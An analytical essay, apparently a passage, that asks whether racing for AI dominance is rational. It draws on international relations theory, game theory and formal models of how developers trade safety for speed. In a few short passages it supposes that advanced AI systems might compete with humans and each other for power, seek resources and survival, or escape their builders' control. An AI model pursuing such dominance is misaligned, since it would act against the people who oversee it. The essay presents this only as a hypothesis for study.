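# Whether a race for AI dominance makes sense, for developers and for advanced AI systems

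## What an AI race is and what being ahead could be worth

Companies, governments and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race to build the most capable systems. They usually assume that somebody will win and that winning will matter a great deal. A developer that believes it is in such a race has more reason to hurry and accept risks than the developer of an ordinary product.

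People use the term "AI race" to describe competition between companies, between states, and involving advanced AI systems themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, investors, researchers and specialised chips, and in some cases to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work. States compete too, above all the United States and China, whose governments want AI for economic growth and military strength. The third kind of race is partly hypothetical. On some accounts, advanced AI systems would compete with one another, and with humans, to become the most powerful. Courts and regulators can restrain companies, but no authority above states can enforce an agreement between them. People disagree about whether anyone would have authority over advanced AI systems.

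A race is a competition in which the order of arrival, and not only the result, decides what each party gets. An inventor who files for a patent a week after a rival, for example, may get nothing, however good the invention. Economists call the extra gain from succeeding first a first-mover advantage. By contrast, the second bakery to open in a town can make a good living and may drive out the first. Much of the AI business resembles the bakeries, since a model released some months after a competitor's can still attract users. But people who call AI development a race are claiming that some prize goes only or mostly to whoever arrives first. In the versions that worry people most, the prize is dominance, meaning enough power to impose one's will on all rivals without unacceptable losses.

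### The premises of a race for dominance

The argument that a party should race for dominance needs four premises.

1. A lead can become decisive or lasting.
2. Whoever builds the system controls it.
3. Being ahead of others is worth much more than sharing in the result.
4. Racing gives a better expected outcome than restraint.

Premise 1 concerns the technology. A six-month lead matters enormously if the leader can use its system to speed up its own research, or to disarm its rivals, before they catch up, and matters little otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

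Hardly anyone had to state premise 2 in earlier arms races, because a bomb does not pursue goals. An advanced AI system might act outside its builders' control, and then they would have gained nothing by being first. If the competitor is itself an AI system, the premise becomes that it could control the successors and copies it makes.

Premise 3 concerns what the parties value, and most of the rest of this section is about it. Premise 4 compares two courses of action by their expected outcomes, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. It does not follow from the other three. Even if a developer is right that a lead would be decisive, that it could control a carefully built system, and that first place is worth far more than second, it could still do worse by racing. Haste makes a carelessly built system more likely, and rivals respond by hurrying too.

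A race can happen even if none of the premises is true. It is enough for one side to believe them, or to suspect that a rival does. A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by the political scientist Jervis (1978) in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, shows how easily planners skip premise 4. The planners were considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money but otherwise be no worse off. They concluded that the balance favoured building. Jervis pointed out that they never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

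### Rank, scarce goods and safety

Relative strength is how powerful an agent is compared with others, as distinct from what it can achieve in absolute terms. It might matter for at least three reasons, although it isn't obvious why anyone should care about it. A person with a comfortable house, for example, still has the same house after a neighbour builds a bigger one.

Some people want rank for its own sake, and growth can't create more first places. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch traced this kind of scarcity to motives such as envy, emulation and pride. Company founders and heads of government can have such motives. Whether an AI system would have them depends on its goals, and many conceivable goals don't involve anyone else's position.

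Hirsch's better-known idea, "positional goods", does not depend on envy. He coined the term but never defined it clearly, and scholars have since used it in conflicting ways. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructed a definition from Hirsch's book, on which positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land, undiscovered tourist destinations and leadership jobs. Ordinary goods are scarce too, but their supply grows as technology improves, so many more people can have them later.

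When the supply of a good is fixed, people compete for rank. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three applicants with the best qualifications. If everybody studies longer, the same number of people get the jobs, but after more years of study. *Progress on Tiptoe*, The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of Hirsch's book, compared this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. Hirsch described such competition as zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly right, since a neighbourhood can often take a few more houses without being spoiled. Tyssedal also notes that Hirsch objected mainly to the waste, because the competitors together end up worse off than they could have been with some coordination.

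The economist Robert Frank offers a rival definition, which picks out goods whose value depends heavily on comparison with others of the same kind. Applied to AI, his definition would lead us to look for competition where people or machines care about comparisons. On Hirsch's account, as Tyssedal stresses, wasteful competition can arise even among parties who care nothing for status, because there is not enough of something intrinsically desirable. His example is access to the seashore, which people want for the sea itself.

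Hirsch's distinction applies to the prizes of an AI race, only some of which are positional. New medicines, cheaper software and scientific discoveries are not, because their supply can grow once they exist, and a country that gets them second loses some time and perhaps some profit. Chips and electricity are scarce in any given year, but new factories and power stations can increase the supply. Sole control of a market and the power to write rules that everyone else must follow are positional. Premise 3 is strong for positional prizes and weak for prizes like medicines, so the promise of cured diseases is a reason to develop AI, perhaps soon, but not much of a reason to develop it before somebody else does. More prizes could be positional for AI systems, given the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as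 resources and survival.

Safety is the hardest reason to dismiss. Even an agent that doesn't care about rank and already has everything it wants has reason to watch how strong its neighbours are, because a strong enough neighbour could take what it has. The usefulness of military strength depends on how much the other side has.

### Absolute and relative gains

International relations scholars argued about how much this matters in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) defines absolute gains as the direct benefits that states receive from cooperating. Relative gains arise from differences in those benefits, so no state makes a relative gain if the benefits are shared evenly.

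Suppose a state can choose between two deals. The first gives it 10 and its partner 12, and the second gives it 8 and its partner 5. A state that cares only about its own total takes the 10. Now suppose it subtracts k for every unit by which its partner comes out ahead. The first deal is then worth 10 − 2k and the second is still worth 8, so the state takes the 8 if k is greater than 1.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula. If V is the state's own payoff and W its partner's, its utility is

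U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps. Here a lead of one's own also counts as a benefit, so the 8-and-5 deal is worth 8 + 3k and the switch comes sooner, at k = 0.4. That is an awkward feature. Grieco thought of states as defensive, anxious not to fall behind, while the formula taken literally also describes a state that would pay to get further ahead. The same ambiguity runs through talk of an AI race, where "we must not lose" and "we must win" can sound like one policy.

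In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco argued against neoliberal institutionalists, who held that states can cooperate without a world government and that international institutions help them do it. He said they had misunderstood the realist view of anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. On that view, a partner may cheat, but even one that keeps its word can gain more from the deal and use the extra strength later.

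Duncan Snidal answered in 1991 that the worry shrinks as the number of states grows. To illustrate with the two deals, suppose there are four other states, one of which is the partner and three of which get nothing. The 10-and-12 deal leaves the state 7 ahead of the others' average of 3, while the 8-and-5 deal leaves it 6.75 ahead of an average of 1.25. Even a state that cared only about its lead over the average would take the deal that favours its partner, because both pull away from everyone else. This result depends heavily on averaging, though, and a state that fears one rival in particular gets little comfort from outpacing three harmless ones. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputed Snidal's result, arguing that it depended on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. The result is least reassuring where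 two parties are far ahead of the rest, which is how people commonly picture the United States and China in AI.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) presents a model in which states become more or less concerned with relative gains because their constraints change, not their preferences. Others had traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. The constraint that matters in Powell's model is how much states would lose by fighting. If they would lose so much that nobody would use force, a state isn't harmed by letting its partner gain more. But when the losses are small enough that force might be used, a relative loss today can become an absolute loss later, and cooperation breaks down.

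A toy version, much cruder than Powell's model, shows the mechanism. Suppose that after the deal, whichever side has more can attack and seize everything the other holds, but loses 15 in the fighting. The partner with 12 could take the state's 10, but it would finish with 7, so it doesn't attack and the state keeps its 10. If the attacker loses only 3, the partner attacks and finishes with 19, and the state has nothing. Foreseeing this, the state refuses the 10-and-12 deal, and the partner refuses the 8-and-5 deal for the same reason, even though both sides care only about their own totals.

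In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accepted that Powell's model was constructive but complained that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. A wish for prestige would presumably be one. Miller (2024), a political scientist, is harsher about the whole debate in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. He argues that when two states divide something worth fighting over, more for one is always less for the other, so all gains are relative and there is no choice between two kinds. That is convincing for a disputed border but much less so for a vaccine, which two countries can both have. Miller also takes from Powell's later work the point that how much a state worries about relative gains is an effect of its security environment, though scholars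 had been treating it as a cause. This point holds even for goods that both countries can have.

For AI, premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 1. If a lead in AI would make it easy to coerce or disarm others, every party has reason to care about relative strength, even those that only want to be left alone. If it would not, there is little reason to prefer 8 over 10, apart from rank and positional goods. This reasoning applies to AI systems as well as states, because it assumes only that an agent prefers to have more of what it wants.

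### Games in which everyone races

People usually describe races in terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may be good for nobody.

In the prisoner's dilemma it is bad for everybody. The payoffs below are Miller's, with the choices relabelled for two AI developers. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

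| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| A races | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −10 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get −5, although both could have had −1. Over three rounds, each gets −15 if both race and −3 if both hold back, so the prospect of meeting again can make restraint worthwhile. Jervis notes that defection (here, racing) is the only rational choice if the players meet once, but not if the game repeats indefinitely. Miller observes that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round. A decisive lead in AI would have that effect, which limits how far repetition can encourage restraint.

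The advice changes if just one payoff does. Suppose a developer that races alone gets −2 instead of 0, perhaps because an unopposed racer still runs risks that it would rather avoid. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. This gives two equilibria, and the players' problem is to reach the better one together. This is a coordination game, and the version with these preferences is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts but who may each run off after a rabbit. Jervis stresses that the hunters can fail to catch the stag even though they all prefer it, since a hunter who doubts the others has reason to leave first, and voicing the doubt makes the others doubt too.

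If we instead keep the original table but make the outcome in which both race much worse, say −20 each, the game becomes Chicken. Each side would still prefer to race while the other holds back, but if one side is certain to race, the other now does better to hold back. Anyone recommending a policy therefore first needs to know which game the parties are in, and that depends on how bad it is to come second and how bad it is for everyone to hurry. Formal models of AI races are attempts to put values on both.

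### The security dilemma

When one side acts out of fear of coming second, it can create the same fear in its rivals. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even when it means them no harm. Putting bars on the windows of a house alarms only burglars, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies and trade. Germany therefore had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended.

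According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends most of all on how much a state loses if it is exploited, which is the −10 in the table. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. He cites the American argument over whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about whether to race because they disagreed about premise 1.

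Two further variables concern weapons, and the first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it is less than a dollar, a threatened state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, the rival responds with a smaller addition still, and the build-up settles down. If attack is cheaper, each side tends to buy offensive forces and has reason to strike first. Governments can badly misjudge which has the advantage. Before 1914, most European decision makers remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected whoever moved first to win the next one. Trenches and machine guns instead gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

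*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model of two states and several historical examples to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Jervis could still be right that such an advantage ordinarily makes things worse.

The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can arm to make itself safer without threatening anyone. This distinction looks hard to draw for AI. A system that finds flaws in its owner's software so they can be repaired can also find flaws in other people's software, and better general reasoning is useful for almost any purpose. A government that funds AI research purely for protection would therefore have difficulty proving that this is its only aim.

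The dilemma is worse when the parties do not know they are in it. A state that regards its own arms as obviously defensive will read a rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Jervis gives equal weight to the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its position. Officials judging a rival's AI programme can make either mistake from much the same evidence.

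## How the value of winning sets the risk that racers take

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have tried to calculate how much danger rational competitors would accept in an AI race. In all their models, a developer can give up some safety to go faster, which improves its own chance of winning but exposes everyone to a greater risk of disaster. Each model also includes a number for how much better it is to come first than second, which represents the value of relative strength.

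### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

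A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A team that cares only about its absolute benefit from AI, and expects to benefit no matter who builds it, has an enmity close to 0.

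Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. All the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

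- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the gain is εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore

s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, the arithmetic gives:

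| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

When μ is 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the danger with two teams but only a quarter of it with five. The danger is zero whenever e is no greater than μ/n, so two teams can each have an enmity of up to 0.5 and still take every precaution, while ten teams would have to keep theirs at or below 0.1. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. When there are many teams, each one probably won't win, so it has less reason to be careful.

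### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, a risk of about 56% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when each team knows both.

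A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it will probably lose the race and never face the risk. A stronger team can foresee this and has to give up some safety to stay ahead. With these numbers, each team in equilibrium chooses a safety level equal to two thirds of its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6 and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2.

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety slightly below s − Δ. Winning that way would give the runner-up about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. At e = 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.5 can therefore choose total safety and still win, while a leader with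 a gap of 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2. Teams that learn they are nearly equal in capability drop most of their precautions.

This result depends on an extreme assumption, which is that the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If k is a state's performance after it has paid for safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

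1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. By this formula a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10, and practically always at m = 100. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners drastically when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of their positions is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers still have to search widely for something that works. If AI advances mainly because companies spend more on methods they already understand, the AI race would be closer to the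 decisive, more dangerous kind.

The history of the atomic bomb also counts against the idea that ignorance of a rival's progress is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American officials put development ahead of safety partly because they were unsure how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A closer race can also lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a leader and a laggard who can each delay using a risky technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind takes the risk while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So whether to avoid a close race depends on how much each side minds losing.

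### Two countries and the prize for second place

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, model the value of winning differently in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting AGI later. The difference, A − B, is the value of relative strength.

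If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the shared danger.

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the country does better by accelerating if that exceeds c. If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears c whatever it does, so it does better by accelerating whenever A is greater than B. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

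The table uses illustrative values of A = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 1. It shows what a country gets, calculated from RAND's formulas, when the second country's prize is 4 and when it is 8.

| What the country and its rival do | B = 4 | B = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 9 |
| The country accelerates alone | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 8 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 4.8 | 7.6 |

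At B = 4, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1. At B = 8, the gain is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so a country whose rival holds back gets 9 by holding back too and 8.4 by accelerating. The dilemma has become a coordination game, and the switch comes at B = 5. The danger of AGI and the winner's prize are the same as before, but the loser does better. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could have this effect.

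Such a promise wouldn't end the race by itself. At B = 8, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 8 by accelerating and 7.6 by holding back, so two countries that distrust each other can stay in a race that neither wants. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, since each country needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

Part of the problem comes from the model's assumption that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, which the paper lists as a limitation. If the cost is instead 1 when one country accelerates and 2 when both do, then at B = 8 mutual acceleration is worth only 7, and holding back is best whatever the rival does. At B = 4, accelerating is still better whatever the rival does, though only by 5 to 4.8 if the rival also accelerates.

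Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and meanwhile both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, joint restraint is stable when its return per round exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

With B = 4, the second bracket is 0.2. The required margin is about 0.02 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 1.8 when it has a 90% chance. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI looks closer. The condition also requires careful development to yield a higher payoff in the meantime than accelerating alone, which is doubtful for any country or company that gains customers by releasing first.

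The requirement is weaker if the countries can punish each other. Suppose both agree to keep to the baseline, and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. When AGI is far enough away, the agreement can hold as long as both countries do better per round when they both show restraint than when they both accelerate. Each side must still be able to detect a breach.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

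In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ruin is never worse than the worst kind of defeat, since the two are equal at e = 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that tests the common claim that no state could rationally accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition, so they have a stake in the answer, but anyone can check their formulas.

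Two states compete, and four quantities describe their situation.

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how far below zero a catastrophe would leave both states. It can be greater than 1.
- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how much chance there is in who wins.

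Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses takes complete precautions, so its win would be safe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its win would carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes this severe at 10% or more.

With equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If s is the safety of a racing state, pausing beside a pausing rival pays when

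C > (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × ½ − 1

and pausing beside a racing rival pays when

C > (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × ½ − 1

With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these become C > 2.59W − 1 and C > 9.86W − 1. The table gives the value that C must exceed, calculated from the formulas. The preprint shows these values in charts instead.

| | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 |
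|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a pausing rival | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Beside a racing rival | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The bar for pausing is much higher when the rival is racing, because pausing alone removes so little of the danger. It cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the reckless rival will then probably win. If the rival is pausing, there is no danger unless the state itself races.

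These thresholds divide the possible situations into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds.

- In Preemption, both states race. With equal capabilities, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is where C is below 1.6.
- In Trust, each state wants to do what the other does. Here C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, even if they distrust each other. With equal capabilities this needs C above 8.9.
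- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This needs a gap. At Δ = 0.2, with W and σ unchanged, it happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

In the Subversion example, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused and 62% of the time if only the laggard raced, so it can be careful and still be the likely winner. The laggard would win only 12% of the time if both paused, and racing while the frontrunner pauses would roughly triple that.

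At W = 1, a beaten state gets 0 and a winner gets 1, so C = 8.9 means that losing control is worse than defeat by almost nine times as much as victory is better than defeat. A government that equates losing control with human extinction would presumably set C far higher, while one that imagines an expensive accident would set it below 1.6. Two governments that agree on everything about their rivalry could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

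Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show where any government would put C on this scale.

The formulas convert safety given up directly into speed, so the 15% figure affects both safety and speed. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the thresholds at W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would be about 2.9 and 5.2, so it would be harder to justify joining a pause and easier to justify pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins, even when both states pause. The "pause" is therefore a race with full precautions. The model has no payoff for a moratorium in which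 nobody builds superintelligence, which would leave both states roughly where they are now.

### A small prize in a decisive contest

In each of these models, putting less value on winning lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. A competitor's incentive to cut corners is the value of winning multiplied by how much cutting corners improves its odds, and each model has a separate quantity for the odds. The models, including Polborn's, which is described below, compare as follows.

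| | Value of coming first | How far cutting corners improves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | enmity, e | more when μ is small |
| Abraham and colleagues | A − B | 0.5 − x |
| Roussel and colleagues | winner's advantage, W | more when σ is small |
| Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* | prize, π | more when α is large |

Polborn, an economist and political scientist at Vanderbilt University, shows that competitors can all act extremely recklessly even when they value winning far less than they fear ruin. This can happen when their odds of winning are very sensitive to how much risk they take.

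Each racer chooses how many restrictions to put on its AI. Fewer restrictions make the system stronger in a later contest, but below some minimum, which nobody knows in advance, the system destroys everyone. Winning the contest is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0, and being destroyed is worth −1. The number α measures how strongly the contest favours a slightly stronger system.

A lone developer would take no risk, because it would win the prize anyway. If a less careful rival joins the race, the careful developer can loosen its restrictions to match without making ruin more likely, because the rival's system already sets that risk. Matching the rival also gives the careful developer some chance of winning, so both end up with equally loose restrictions. The competitor that values winning most determines how loose those restrictions are, since it has the strongest reason to loosen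 them a little further.

Suppose π = 0.1 for both developers, so that ruin is ten times as bad as winning is good. At α = 30, making its system 1% stronger than an equal rival's raises a developer's chance of winning by about 7.5 percentage points. That gain is worth about 0.0075, so the developer will accept up to about 0.75 percentage points of extra risk of ruin to get it. Taking the rival's choice as given, it would be irrational to refuse. The rival then has the same reason to accept more risk, and neither ends up ahead. In Polborn's worked example, where the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions, the probability of catastrophe is about 42% at α = 30 and about 7% at α = 3. Both figures describe the safest equilibrium, and there is always another in which everyone abandons restraint completely.

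If α stays at 30 and the prize falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk still falls to about 7%. Making the contest a tenth as decisive, with the prize unchanged, reduces the risk by about the same amount. So when people say they fear catastrophe far more than they want to win, that doesn't show they will compete safely.

Polborn illustrates changing attitudes with Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. Compton first thought that even Nazi rule would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind". He later agreed to continue when calculations put the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could bound the risk so exactly "pure fantasy".

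The result also makes it less useful to persuade developers one at a time. If one of two competitors comes to care much less about winning, but still cares a little, the level of risk in this model doesn't change, because the more reckless competitor sets it and the other matches it. This conclusion is too pessimistic if each additional careless system adds its own danger, since a developer's restraint would then reduce the risk even while its rival stayed reckless.

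Polborn and Armstrong's team also disagree about how many competitors are safest. Armstrong and colleagues usually find more danger with more teams, and suggest encouraging groups to merge. In Polborn's model, two competitors are the most dangerous number, provided the prize is worth no more than the loss from ruin. With α = 30 and π = 0.1, going from two competitors to five lowers the risk from 42% to 32%. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which gives a team in a crowded field less reason to be careful. Polborn assumes that any system can ruin everyone, so carelessness is equally dangerous to a developer however many rivals it has, but a small improvement is less likely to beat them all when there are more of them.

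### Does safety fall to the bottom?

A race with a 50% chance of disaster is terrible, but its competitors still take some precautions, whereas in a race to the bottom they drop them all. According to a machine-written abstract of his unpublished note *AI races*, Toby Ord uses a simple model with minimal assumptions to argue that companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very low safety, because all of them have better alternatives. For example, they could choose at random who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one component, such as publishing safety research.

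The two-team case above shows how much a random choice could be worth. With e = 1 and μ = 1, each team wins half the time and the winner's AI works half the time, so racing is worth 0.25 to each team. If they instead toss a coin, with the loser dropping out and the winner proceeding with total safety, each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5, even at the model's maximum level of enmity. But after the toss, the losing team expects nothing and would gain by secretly starting again. Ord's alternatives therefore need something like the verification that Abraham and colleagues call for.

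Racers also have a reason to limit carelessness without any agreement. In the two-player model in the forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a team gains by moving money from safety to speed only if the proportional fall in the chance of a friendly AI, divided by the proportional rise in the team's chance of winning, is less than the relative loss it expects if the other side wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that loss is e when both sides are equally safe. At e = 0.2, a team gains from cutting its safety by 1% only if this raises its chance of winning by more than 5%. The trade also gets worse as safety falls, because going from 1 to 0.9 gives up a tenth of a team's safety, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 gives up half.

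This restraint is weak when a small cut in safety brings a large gain in speed, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model safety falls to zero as μ approaches zero. Ord's doubt seems a reasonable objection to the idea that a race to the bottom is inevitable. It is much less reassuring about intermediate levels of safety, where competitors can keep many of their precautions and still run an appalling risk.

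### What the models take for granted

All these models assume a trade-off between speed and safety. This is plausible, but Abraham and colleagues mention that accelerated development might cause minor accidents, a public backlash and delay. In that case, cutting corners might not improve the odds of winning at all.

The modellers also fix the value of winning in advance, but under the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm the other, racing would itself increase enmity and so raise the risk that both sides accept. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about A, B and c, though one government might think the danger serious and the other imaginary. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one rational player leaves out the people inside it, such as a president who faces an election in four years. In other researchers' models, developers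 copy whichever strategy has worked best, an approach that has also led to experiments with people.

Only a disaster can keep a winner from benefiting. If the winner avoids disaster, it can control and fully use what it has built, as premise 2 of the argument for racing requires. Without that control, the reward for racing would disappear from all these formulas.

The largest assumption is that the race has one finishing line and one winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to decide the outcome. In RAND's model, exactly one country develops AGI, and the game then ends. Roussel and colleagues stop their race at the first superintelligence, though they concede that the loser might later build its own. Polborn departs furthest from this assumption. All his competitors end up with working systems, and the prize can be a share instead of the whole, but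 they still compete in a single contest.

None of them argues at length that AI will be like this, and the results are sensitive to this assumption. In the RAND example with B = 4, coming first is worth 6 more than coming second, and both countries accelerate. Suppose only half of that difference goes to whoever arrives first, and each country has an even chance of winning the other half later. Arriving first is then worth only 3 more on average, and the gain from accelerating falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which is less than the cost of 1.

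## Whether any lead in AI could be decisive

Formal models of AI races assume premise 1 of the argument for racing, that a lead in AI can become decisive or lasting. Whether this is true depends mainly on how fast a leader could pull ahead and how fast others could copy its advances.

### What counts as decisive

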